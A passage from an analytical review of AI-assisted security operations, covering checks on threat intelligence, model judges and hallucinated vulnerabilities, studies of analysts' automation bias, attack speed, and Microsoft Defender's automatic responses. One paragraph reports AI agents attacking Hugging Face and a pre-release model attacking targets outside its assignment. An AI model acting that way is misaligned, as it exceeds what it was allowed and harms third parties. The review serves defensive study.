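Agreement between two sources is also weaker evidence if a platform asked 88. Suppose each of the 88 wrongly flags 1% of harmless indicators, independently of the others. The probability that at least two flag a given harmless indicator is

1 − 0.99^88 − 88 × 0.01 × 0.99^87,

or about 22%. If each source is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the probability falls to 0.4%. A threshold of two flags can therefore be quite safe or nearly useless depending on the quality of the individual sources. The 600 indicators cannot show which is the case for VirusTotal, because they all came from threat reports and the study included no set of known harmless ones.

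Ali and colleagues combine the three platforms' verdicts into one, giving more weight to platforms that draw on more sources. The combined verdict matched AlienVault's for 87.4% of indicators, VirusTotal's for 79.4% and MetaDefender's for 39.6%. They conclude that AlienVault is the most reliable, but these percentages measure agreement with a verdict based partly on AlienVault's own.

Combining the platforms even seems to have made the result worse. MetaDefender flagged almost no indicators but matched the combined verdict 39.6% of the time, so the combined verdict must have been "harmless" for roughly 40% of the indicators. If most of the threat reports were right, VirusTotal alone would have been more accurate.

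### Scoring the source

Another common approach is to score the source instead of the claim. According to *False Alarms, Real Damage*, threat-intelligence pipelines have typically relied on trusted sources. If 95% of a firm's past indicators proved correct, then 95% is a fair first estimate of the chance that its next one is correct.

But every indicator from the firm gets the same score, so the score cannot show which 5% are wrong. In the fictitious report, the criminals' domain and the real delivery firm's website come from the same page by the same author, so a check based on the score will either accept both or reject both.

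Source scores also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A researcher who reports a newly discovered attack on a new blog has no record, so the report may score lower than a rumour repeated by a well-known news site. An automatic score may not measure accuracy at all. Some tools check whether security scanners flag the source's website as dangerous, but a safe website can publish false reports.

### A second model as judge

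A company can also use a second model to check whether the first one's output is right. If the second model has the original report, it can often determine whether the output matches the report. Without a reference, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models with questions about Monperrus's own life, since he could recognise any error in their answers. The best judge models identified known errors with an F1 score of 0.93. That is encouraging, but the truth about an attack is rarely so well known. Meng and colleagues also found that a model judge often disagreed with human annotators on why answers about threats had failed.

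Judges can also report faults that do not exist. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, apparently because the request implied that some existed. In other tests, models changed their judgement of a program after someone renamed its variables, which did not affect what the program did. A judge told to look for errors in threat reports might behave similarly.

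#### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

The training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, matters a great deal for judges. *HalluCVE* tests five models on 1,000 vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026, some of them after the models' cutoffs. When asked about those published after their cutoffs, models invented details in up to 100% of cases, and often did so confidently instead of declining to answer.

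The benchmark combines four signals to detect invented details: whether the answer follows from a reference text, how well its facts and wording match that text, a model's review of the answer, and disagreement between models. Average scores on the resulting hallucination index ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. These scores describe how much the models invented but do not show how often the four signals were right.

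Each signal has a weakness when the vulnerability is new. The two that compare texts need a published description, and the first warning about an attack can appear before that description exists. A model that reviews the answer may also lack information about the vulnerability. Disagreement between models is probably more useful, since made-up details are unlikely to match across models. But if only one model has access to a new report, the answer that differs from the rest may be correct.

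If a vulnerability already has an official entry, a company can avoid most of this by fetching the entry and giving it to the model. An ordinary program can then check that the affected versions and severity score in the model's output exactly match the entry.

### Combining the checks

Checks that use different evidence could cover one another's gaps. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris present VeraCTI, a system that combines several such checks. It extracts up to ten key phrases from a report and searches the web for articles that support or contradict them. It also looks up addresses, domains, hashes and vulnerability numbers in outside databases, and scans the website that published the report. A language model then estimates from these results how likely the report is to be false.

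The test used 50 genuine reports, 50 fabricated ones and 50 partly altered ones. The genuine reports came from sources such as official advisories and security vendors. Language models wrote the fabricated ones, and the researchers made the partly altered ones by changing details in genuine reports.

| Type of report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fabricated | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
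| Partly altered | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

VeraCTI recognised 48 of the 50 fabricated reports but only 39 of the 50 altered ones. An altered report has only one wrong detail, so the web search still finds plenty of support for the rest. This is a serious weakness for automatic response, because one wrong domain in an otherwise accurate report is enough to get the wrong domain blocked. Models that misread genuine reports produce the same kind of error.

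The precision on genuine reports implies that only about four of the 100 fabricated and altered reports passed as genuine. VeraCTI therefore often flagged altered reports as suspect even when it put them in the wrong group. That would be enough for a company that only wants to know whether to hold a report back. The figure of four is approximate because the published rates do not correspond to any consistent set of counts.

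#### The reports it wrongly rejected

VeraCTI rejected six of the 50 genuine reports. According to Janku and colleagues, these often described emerging threats that other sources had not yet covered, or contained few indicators. This follows from the design, which treats an indicator missing from outside databases as a possible inconsistency.

In practice, VeraCTI would reject far more genuine reports than fabricated ones, because fabricated reports would be much rarer than in the test, where two in three reports were fabricated or altered. If a company received 1,000 reports, 10 of them fabricated, then at the measured rates VeraCTI would reject about 119 of the 990 genuine reports and nine or ten of the fabricated ones, so more than nine in ten rejections would be wrong. This does little harm if an analyst looks at the rejected reports, but if the pipeline deletes them, the company loses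 about an eighth of its genuine intelligence, including much of what it most needs to know.

#### What counts as support

In a sample analysis, VeraCTI rates a report about CVE-2023-50164, a flaw in the web software Apache Struts, as almost certainly genuine and lists six supporting sources. At least two of them score nine out of ten even though they are about a similar flaw from the following year. An article on the same subject does not necessarily support the claim. The news articles among the six may also be based on Apache's own announcement, in which case they add little to it.

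The model assigns its own weight to each kind of evidence, and its settings allow some randomness, so the same report could get a different score if it were scored again. A company that wants to use the score in a playbook would do better to fix the weights in ordinary code.

### Detecting machine-written reports

In *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts* (Route Fifty, 2021), researchers describe their own early experiment, in which fake threat descriptions written by a model fooled professional threat hunters.

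Later studies had similar results and also tested whether software could detect fabricated intelligence better than people. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), annotators could not distinguish fabricated intelligence from genuine reports, whether or not they had studied computer science. The paper also provides a public dataset and baseline results for existing misinformation detectors.

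Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, used TinyLlama, a small language model, to produce synthetic reports. Security professionals who tried to identify them were right about 50% of the time. A detector that the researchers trained was right 98.5% of the time on its test set but 88.5% on unseen data, where its error rate was nearly eight times as high. Reports from a newer and larger model could raise that error rate further.

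Even a perfect detector of this kind would determine only whether a machine wrote the text, which is not one of the four questions at the start. Security firms increasingly use models to draft their reports, as Microsoft's analysts do, so a company that blocked all machine-written intelligence would lose a growing share of the accurate material. It would also still accept a false report that a person wrote by mistake. A detector's result is more useful as a reason to recheck a report, particularly one from an unknown source.

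### Trying a rule on harmless data

Besides checking the intelligence in these ways, a company can test the finished rule by running it over records of normal activity, where every match should be a false alarm. For example, a rule that blocks the real delivery firm's website would match hundreds of visits by the company's own staff.

A rule that produces no false alarms in a test may still produce them in use. If it matches none of 100,000 harmless domain lookups, its true false positive rate could still be about 3 in 100,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 30 false alarms a day at a million lookups a day. This calculation also assumes that the sample resembles future traffic. Records from the middle of a month, for example, would omit a payroll program that runs on the last day. If an attacker was already in the network when the sample was recorded, the "harmless" data contains real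 attacks, and an engineer might loosen a rule because it correctly matched them.

A rule for a new domain will nearly always pass the test. Nobody at the logistics company looked up parcel-update.example last month, so the rule has no matches, and an engineer cannot tell from the test that the rule will isolate the name resolver. The engineer could find that error by pointing a copy of the rule at a harmless test domain, looking the domain up from one laptop and checking which machine appears in the alert. This takes a few minutes and would have prevented the outage.

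Testing a rule on harmless data also cannot show whether it detects an attack. A rule with a mistyped hash passes every such test, so the company also needs to test the rule on a sample of the attack. Sometimes the only sample is exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and models can generate fake exploit code too. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* describes fabricated vulnerabilities, calls to program functions that do not exist and exploit steps that do not fit together, all presented as confidently as real analysis.

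Running exploit code on an isolated copy of the vulnerable system can show that the code works. If the code fails, the vulnerability may still be real, and a team that takes the failure as proof of safety might leave its servers unpatched. A detection rule that the team writes from the same failed code would raise no alarms on normal traffic, but it would probably also miss a real attack.

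## Studies of the people who check machine output

Automatic checks let some errors through, so many companies want a person to review a model's output before they act on it. This protects them only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong, and few studies measure whether they do. Interviews record what reviewers think they do, and most trials measure how quickly and accurately people work with a tool, without deliberately giving them wrong advice.

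### What practitioners worry about

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were analysts, engineers, managers and people who test their own company's systems by attacking them, and all had used language models. Almost all found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, and they also rated report writing as useful and feasible. Most rejected models for core decisions such as analysing an incident, often because models lack information about the company's systems. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

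In earlier studies, practitioners complained mainly about false alarms. These interviewees were more afraid that an analyst would trust a model that had dismissed a real attack. The researchers described five risks and asked the interviewees to rate each one.

| Risk | How the interviewees rated it | Countermeasures they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Highest in almost all interviews | Review by a person, approval by two people, a second model, training |
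| Invented or wrong output | A majority called the impact critical | Smaller tasks, more information about the company, looking up documents before answering |
| Data leaks | High impact but easy to prevent | Running the model on the company's own servers, separating customers' data |
| Model drift (the model falls behind as attacks change) | Manageable | Keeping models up to date |
| Bias | Sharply divided, with little discussion | One engineer thought it was up to the vendor |

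Many of these countermeasures were only plans. Interviewees in almost every session suggested having the model look up documents before answering, but only one of them did this. Human review was already common, though a few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify the output. One manager said that people skip a review because the model has been right so far, then skip it again, and eventually the model makes the decisions without anyone noticing.

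A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final decision to people. This preference makes sense only if somebody reviews every alarm before a playbook acts on it.

Interviews cannot establish how often analysts miss a model's errors or whether any countermeasure works. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate how carefully they check, and that volunteers for such a study may be unusually interested in models. The ratings also cover only risks that the researchers chose. These did not include attacks on the model, such as hidden instructions in the text it reads, which interviewees raised themselves.

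Records of behaviour are better evidence than opinions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding technical data and wording messages, and kept the decisions for themselves. But a log of questions does not show whether they checked the answers.

### Trials of speed and accuracy

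Microsoft has run several randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), all participants investigated two sample attacks, and half had the assistant. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a similar trial on sign-in and device problems. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), participants investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Half used a product from Dropzone AI, and the rest used ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

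| Trial | Participants | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | 23% faster | 7% higher | Microsoft ran the trial and sells the product |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | 26% faster | 35% higher | Same |
| Bono and Xu | IT administrators | 30% less time | 35% higher | Same |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people with varying experience | 45–61% faster | 22–29% higher | Dropzone AI supported the project |

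The Cloud Security Alliance states that Dropzone AI, one of its corporate members, had no influence on the content. None of the published accounts mentions testing people with deliberately wrong advice, so these trials show that the tools help people work, but not that people catch the tools' mistakes. The alliance's study may not have included a harmless alert. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), it concentrated on cases in which a person has to "validate a malicious finding".

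One of Microsoft's measures could have hidden such mistakes. Participants wrote a summary of the incident, and a model counted how many of 15 key facts it contained. The model was not asked to look for unsupported claims, so invented details did not lower the score. Participants with Copilot could paste in its summary. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 of the facts, while professionals with Copilot included 7.0. Even without Copilot, novices scored higher than professionals (5.9 against 4.7), so the count seems a poor measure of expertise.

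On the questions about how to respond, the task closest to automatic response, professionals took 26% longer with Copilot and were about equally accurate with and without it. Edelman and colleagues think the delay came from Copilot's loading time of 20 seconds or more. They also found that users are bad at judging how much the tool helps. Novices believed it had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only five minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up.

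### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by blocking a harmless domain because the model labeled it malicious. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem that the software did not flag.

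Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested both directly in a security experiment. 167 professional analysts judged 25 emails each. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious, and experts had established which were malicious. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdict and explanation of a Microsoft AI agent, and a control group of 52 saw neither. A third group of 59 got the emails in an order the agent had chosen, but did not know this. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue: a malicious email marked harmless and a harmless email marked malicious.

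| Email | Analysts wrong, with agent | Analysts wrong, without agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, agent says harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent says malicious | 54% | 48% |

Seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the malicious email. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the analysts were randomly assigned to groups and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy. Still, they had reason to trust the agent, since the instructions stated that its "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and following those verdicts greatly reduced false alarms on the other emails.

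Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the difference between 54% and 48% is not statistically significant. But each person saw only one such email, so the test could not rule out an increase of about 25 percentage points. The more worrying result for automatic response is that analysts in both groups wrongly judged about half of these emails malicious. If their approval had been the last step before a block, about half of the wrong blocks would have gone ahead.

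The agent did little harm overall. Each queue contained five malicious emails, and the agent judged four of them correctly. Based on the rates in the table, analysts missed an average of 0.94 of the five with the agent and 0.89 without it. At these rates, analysts with an agent catch more attacks than analysts alone if the agent correctly identifies more than about 83% of them. Below that threshold, the agent's wrong verdicts cause analysts to miss more attacks than its correct verdicts help them find.

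#### Leaving the "harmless" verdicts unread

The Microsoft product also closes emails it classifies as harmless, so no analyst sees them. Most of the productivity gain that Bono reports, up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, comes from closing these emails automatically. He defends the practice by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent.

But the analysts still caught 54% of the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts. Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and that the agent recognises 80% of those, the rate Microsoft measures internally. If 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are also right, it flags 120 emails and closes the other 880 as harmless, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts would need about 26 hours to review the 880, at about 1.8 minutes each. They would catch 13 of the 24, or one for every two hours of work, and raise about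 120 false alarms. Skipping that review is reasonable for routine phishing, but much less so if one missed email could let an attacker into the whole network.

#### Evidence that points the other way

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each with a recommendation labelled as coming from an expert or an AI. The students disagreed with the recommendation more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Because the experiment varied the label rather than whether the advice was correct, it measures suspicion of AI rather than skill at finding its errors. Suspicion may lead reviewers to reject good advice as well as bad.

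Early experience with machine advice may determine how much people trust it later. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of alert sorting, participants who first saw correct advice came to accept it almost automatically, while those who met errors early stayed sceptical even after the advice improved. The evidence is weak because the paper gives no sample size. It also states that everyone saw the same sequence of alerts, so it is unclear how only some could have met errors early.

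Outside security, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Paid online workers, by contrast, often had little reason to be careful. Bono's result is an exception to this pattern, since his participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task.

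In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29. The 7% is not directly comparable with the 46% in Bono's trial, because the 560 assessments include every case in which the AI was right. The rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher.

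### Can better design make people check?

Many of the practitioners interviewed wanted models to explain their reasoning. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. An analyst can easily check a quotation against the threat report it came from, but checking a paragraph on why a login looks suspicious may take as long as checking the login itself.

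*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants classified simulated alerts correctly 65% of the time with only a confidence display, 71% with a short written explanation and 78% when they could see what would have changed the verdict. They did best, at 82%, with a confidence display and an optional written explanation. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The experiment had no group without AI, and the paper does not report separate results for wrong advice, so the study cannot show whether any of the explanations helped people catch errors. Novices tended to trust the written explanations too much, yet Rajhans recommends them as the main kind for junior analysts.

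Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's verdict is more promising, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which loses most of the time the model was supposed to save.

Training might help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks than the general public, after adjusting for age and other differences. But the academy also selects its cadets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

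### How much work review takes

In the field data in the next section, an automated system completes 8,500 investigations in a day. If people reviewed all of them at ten minutes each, the work would take about 1,417 hours, or 177 eight-hour shifts, every day. With each analyst working five shifts a week, the company would need about 248 analysts, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

The result depends heavily on the time per case. Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email, which would reduce the total to 35 shifts. In *Cry Wolf* (2020), an experiment without AI advice, participants classified 50 simulated alerts in a median of 15.6 minutes, or 19 seconds each. At that speed, fewer than six shifts would be enough, but analysts would barely have time to open a log.

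At ten minutes per case, an analyst reviews 48 investigations in a shift. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the analyst sees a wrong verdict about once every two shifts. The interviewees expected people to stop checking after long runs of correct verdicts like these.

A company could review only the cases that would trigger a response. If these were 2% of the total, or 170 a day, reviewing them would take three and a half shifts. The other 8,330 would go unreviewed, and if one in a thousand were a missed attack, there would be about eight a day. Checking a random sample of 100 of these cases each day would take about two more shifts, and the sample would include a missed attack roughly every ten days. If reviewers failed to recognise 46% of the missed attacks in the sample, as in Bono's trial, they would find one about every 18 days. Sampling can reveal that a system is getting worse,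 but it stops very few individual errors.

Security staff already report a heavier load. In a survey by ISC2, which certifies security professionals, 65% of respondents said they spend more time deciding when to trust AI, and 63% said they spend more time reviewing its output (*Rethinking AI impact on cybersecurity roles*, 2026). The survey covered 856 security professionals, according to Channel Insider's *ISC2* (2026). SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* adds that 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. Errors are therefore widespread across organisations, but the figure does not measure how many recommendations were wrong. ISC2 (2026) also found that half of the participants' organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable for such outcomes, so an analyst can be blamed for a verdict they had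 no time to check.

### The dispute over approval

Joe Slowik of Dataminr, a company that sells AI-based threat alerts, argued at a conference in June 2026 that processes that wait for a person "just don't adapt to new adversary timescales". Infosecurity Magazine reports his example of React2Shell, a vulnerability that attackers exploited within hours, while a team without AI might have needed days to write a report on how to react. He also said that people would still make decisions, with help from AI, so his argument is stronger against slow manual research than against requiring approval. The trials support the argument against slow research, since analysts with AI worked faster. None of them tested whether software contains attacks better when nobody has to approve its actions, and the harm from a ten-minute wait depends on how fast real attacks move.

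Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* accepts the need for speed but sets four conditions. The software should have information about what a machine does and what depends on it, its powers should start narrow and grow gradually, people should be able to undo its actions quickly, and they should understand why it acted. The article presents no data, and it may have a commercial purpose because it promotes its approach under the label "Trusted Autonomy".

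Limiting automatic responses to narrow, reversible actions reduces the harm of a mistake even without a careful reviewer, which lowers the threshold for acting before a check. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues made this argument about wrongly locked accounts, which an administrator can unlock the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. But people can undo a mistake only if they notice it. The owner of a locked account will complain, but when a system dismisses a real attack, there may be no one to raise the alarm. Reversibility is therefore a good safeguard for blocking and isolation but a poor one for closing alerts. Of the four conditions, explanation has the weakest support, because a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

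The article also calls an analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability". Bono's results partly support this, although his analysts approved about half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts even when they could examine the email and all its attachments. In the earlier base-rate example, 792 of 892 alarms were false. If analysts confirmed 54% of the false alarms and 88% of the real ones, they would approve about 428 wrong isolations and 88 right ones. Their review would prevent 364 wrong isolations, but 83% of the isolations they approved would still be wrong. These rates come from emails and could be quite different for isolating machines, particularly once analysts learned that most alarms were false.

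Others want to keep human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system that reduced the share of missed attacks on a benchmark from 40.4% to 3.1%, but the paper still recommends human review for high-impact decisions. This is practical if such decisions are rare. A company that considers isolating its order server twice a month can assign an analyst for an hour each time and ask the analyst to reach a verdict before seeing the model's.

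A company can also measure how well its own reviewers check. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes discreetly putting deliberate mistakes into the AI's output to see whether people catch them. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, because if reviewers catch ten, their true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. The company has to make sure that a planted error cannot reach the playbook if a reviewer approves it.

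## Measurements of attack speed and of deployed response systems

The harm caused by a reviewer's ten-minute delay depends on what the attacker does in that time. Security companies publish yearly figures on how quickly attackers act, drawn from the break-ins they see. Several of these companies also sell software that responds without waiting for a reviewer, but they publish much less about how often it is wrong.

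### How quickly attackers move

After breaking into one machine, an attacker usually tries to reach others, a step known as lateral movement. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first access and the move to a second system. It reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

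An average can make the typical attack look slower than it is. If nine attackers each take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 200, the average is 29 minutes, but a defender who responds after 15 minutes is too late nine times out of ten. CrowdStrike's announcement gives neither a median nor the number of cases. An attack that fails on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average includes only attackers who moved beyond it.

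Breakout time is measured from the break-in, and the first alert may come later. At the fictitious logistics company, an analyst reached the laptop's alert after forty minutes and spent another fifteen on it. By then an attacker with an average breakout time would have been on a second machine for at least 26 minutes. Some attackers don't need a second machine. CrowdStrike mentions one intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

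Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems and then pass their access to a second group, which might install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, puts the median time to this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time has fallen because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. The second group doesn't necessarily start working by hand within 22 seconds, but defenders no longer have the hours that used to pass before it got access.

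The 22-second median also applies to few cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. About half of those hand-offs took longer than 22 seconds, so hand-offs within that time occurred in only about 4.5% of investigations.

Many intruders are in no hurry. The median dwell time, which is how long an attacker is in a network before being detected, rose from 11 to 14 days. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT staff. Responding faster doesn't help if the intruder hasn't been detected. Kutscher adds that spies often hide in routers and similar equipment, which typically can't run an endpoint agent that could raise an alert or isolate the device.

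Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Companies tend to hire outside investigators when their own defences have failed, so attacks that automatic systems stopped early are probably rare in the sample.

Kutscher reports that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an estimated seven days, on average, before the vendor released a patch. During that week there may be no public report for a model to read. In that case, a pipeline that turns reports into rules in two minutes would still start days after the first attacks.

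#### Attacks run by models

The two companies differ on how much AI contributed to this speed. CrowdStrike says that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025 and that AI is accelerating attacks. Kutscher also sees attackers using AI, for example in malware that queries a language model while it runs, but attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Neither set of figures gives separate breakout times for attackers with and without AI, so the cause of the acceleration remains unclear.

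Models may already do more than the 2025 data show. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a criminal group that began attacking financial organisations in October 2026 with ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out the attack. OpenAI and the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by The Next Web in September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and the percentage measures the attack's success rate, not its speed.

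### What Microsoft's software does without approval

Microsoft's security suite, Defender, has included automatic attack disruption since 2023. It combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and online applications into one incident, identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and acts against them. Microsoft contrasts this with blocking based on a single indicator. A lookup of parcel-update.example could therefore be one signal among several, but would not be enough to trigger a response by itself.

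The main actions differ in where the block takes effect.

| Action | What happens | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Other computers with Defender refuse to communicate with the suspect one | Also works against machines that have no agent |
| Isolate device | The suspect computer's own agent cuts its connections, except to the security services | Staff workstations only; in preview since May 2026 |
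| Contain user | Protected computers block the account's sign-ins and file access | The account stays active in the company's directory |
| Disable user | The directory suspends the account | The user can lose access everywhere |

According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), containment does little for a laptop in a café because no other company computers are nearby to refuse its connections, whereas isolation works wherever the laptop is.

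Citing Microsoft's documentation, trackr.live reports that Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic on domain controllers (the servers that check logins), name servers and other critical machines, so that their essential functions keep running. The logistics company lacked this safeguard when its playbook isolated the name resolver. The safeguard works only if Defender has correctly identified each machine's role, so trackr.live advises companies to check the roles it has assigned before relying on it.

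According to Microsoft, attack disruption takes these actions without manual approval, even if an administrator has chosen the "Semi" automation level for a group of computers. Administrators can exclude particular users, devices or addresses, or set a whole group to "no automated response", but Microsoft advises against using that setting for more than a few devices.

#### Undoing an action

Security staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident page. Microsoft warns them to finish the investigation first, because an early release could let the attacker continue. Isolation also ends automatically after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. This limits the harm of a mistaken isolation that nobody notices, but it also reconnects an infected machine if nobody has cleaned it by then.

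Reversing an isolation can fail for ordinary reasons. According to the documentation that trackr.live cites, an isolated laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may be unable to reach Defender's cloud service. A script can release machines that stop responding, but it needs fairly recent versions of Windows. If a laptop is switched off when the isolation command is sent, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so the laptop could lose its connection days after an analyst looked at the alert, unless someone cancels the command.

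#### What the figure of 99% means

Microsoft states that it maintains a precision (which it calls a "confidence level") of at least 99% for containment actions, based on live customer data. It decides which of a detector's hits were true by combining machine-learning results, signals from its products and expert classification. It first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done, and then releases them gradually.

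This is a better basis for automatic response than a model's own confidence score, because it comes from outcomes. But Microsoft also supplies the ground truth, and trackr.live notes that it publishes no overall false positive rate. An average over all customers can also hide much lower precision for one of them. If a company's administrators routinely sign in to dozens of machines within minutes, the share of wrong actions there could be well above 1%.

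Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint disrupts approximately 35,000 incidents a month. If all of them involved automatic containment and 1% were contained by mistake, there would be about 350 mistakes a month, each of which could affect several people and machines. The real number could be lower or higher, and the monthly total may include other kinds of protection.

The public evidence on speed consists of single cases. Microsoft describes an attack on the direct-selling company QNET in which the attacker used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch a malicious program. CyberExperts (2026) puts the time to disruption at 128 seconds and reports, citing Microsoft, that the second stage of the attack never arrived. trackr.live cites an older attack with the Akira ransomware, in which Defender blocked the attackers after about 30 minutes. The 128 seconds at QNET is well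 under the average breakout time, but the 30 minutes in the Akira case is not. Microsoft chose both cases to publicise Defender, so they don't show how fast it usually responds.

### When the detection is right and the response does the harm

A detector with perfect precision could still cause an outage. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident in the spring of 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender detected this within minutes, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts did not realise that Defender had imposed the restrictions, so they mistook them for an attacker spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. The intelligence and the response were both sound, and the false alarm arose because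 Defender had not made its actions clear to the analysts.

Attackers could cause that confusion on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a technique in which an intruder triggers high-confidence detections so that the defensive software locks out its own organisation. After observing the 2025 incident, Enriquez built a test network with 18 users. CSO Online reports that he imitated an attacker working by hand through several accounts. Defender disabled all 18 users' accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

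Microsoft's precision figure does not rule this out, because the activity imitated an attack and a reviewer could count every detection as correct. The damage depends on how many accounts Defender may disable at once and on whether it exempts the last working administrator's account. Enriquez therefore calls for safeguards based on an account's privileges and the response's effect on the whole system.

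The test was small, using a network of 18 accounts in a student's laboratory, and an attacker who wanted to repeat it in a large company would first need a foothold in enough accounts. The finding is still serious because people were supposed to be able to undo the automatic response, but it disabled an account they might need to do so. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper to CSO Online. Its spokesperson recommended leaving attack disruption on and excluding specific users or devices where necessary, because an attacker given even a few more minutes can do significant damage.

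### SentinelOne and Blackpoint

SentinelOne's August 2026 release lets a model help choose the response to an alert. Its Purple AI investigates the alert and reaches a verdict, and an automated workflow uses the verdict and evidence to call the next step. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, security teams build reusable blocks of actions in advance and decide when the system may act alone and when it must wait for a person. This resembles the compromise between a playbook and a free agent in which a model investigates freely but picks its actions from a preset list.

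Each customer's settings therefore determine which actions run without approval. One company might let the system isolate laptops, while another might only let it open tickets. SentinelOne states that teams can trace, audit and override every action, but an override may come too late if the action is permanent, such as deleting a file.

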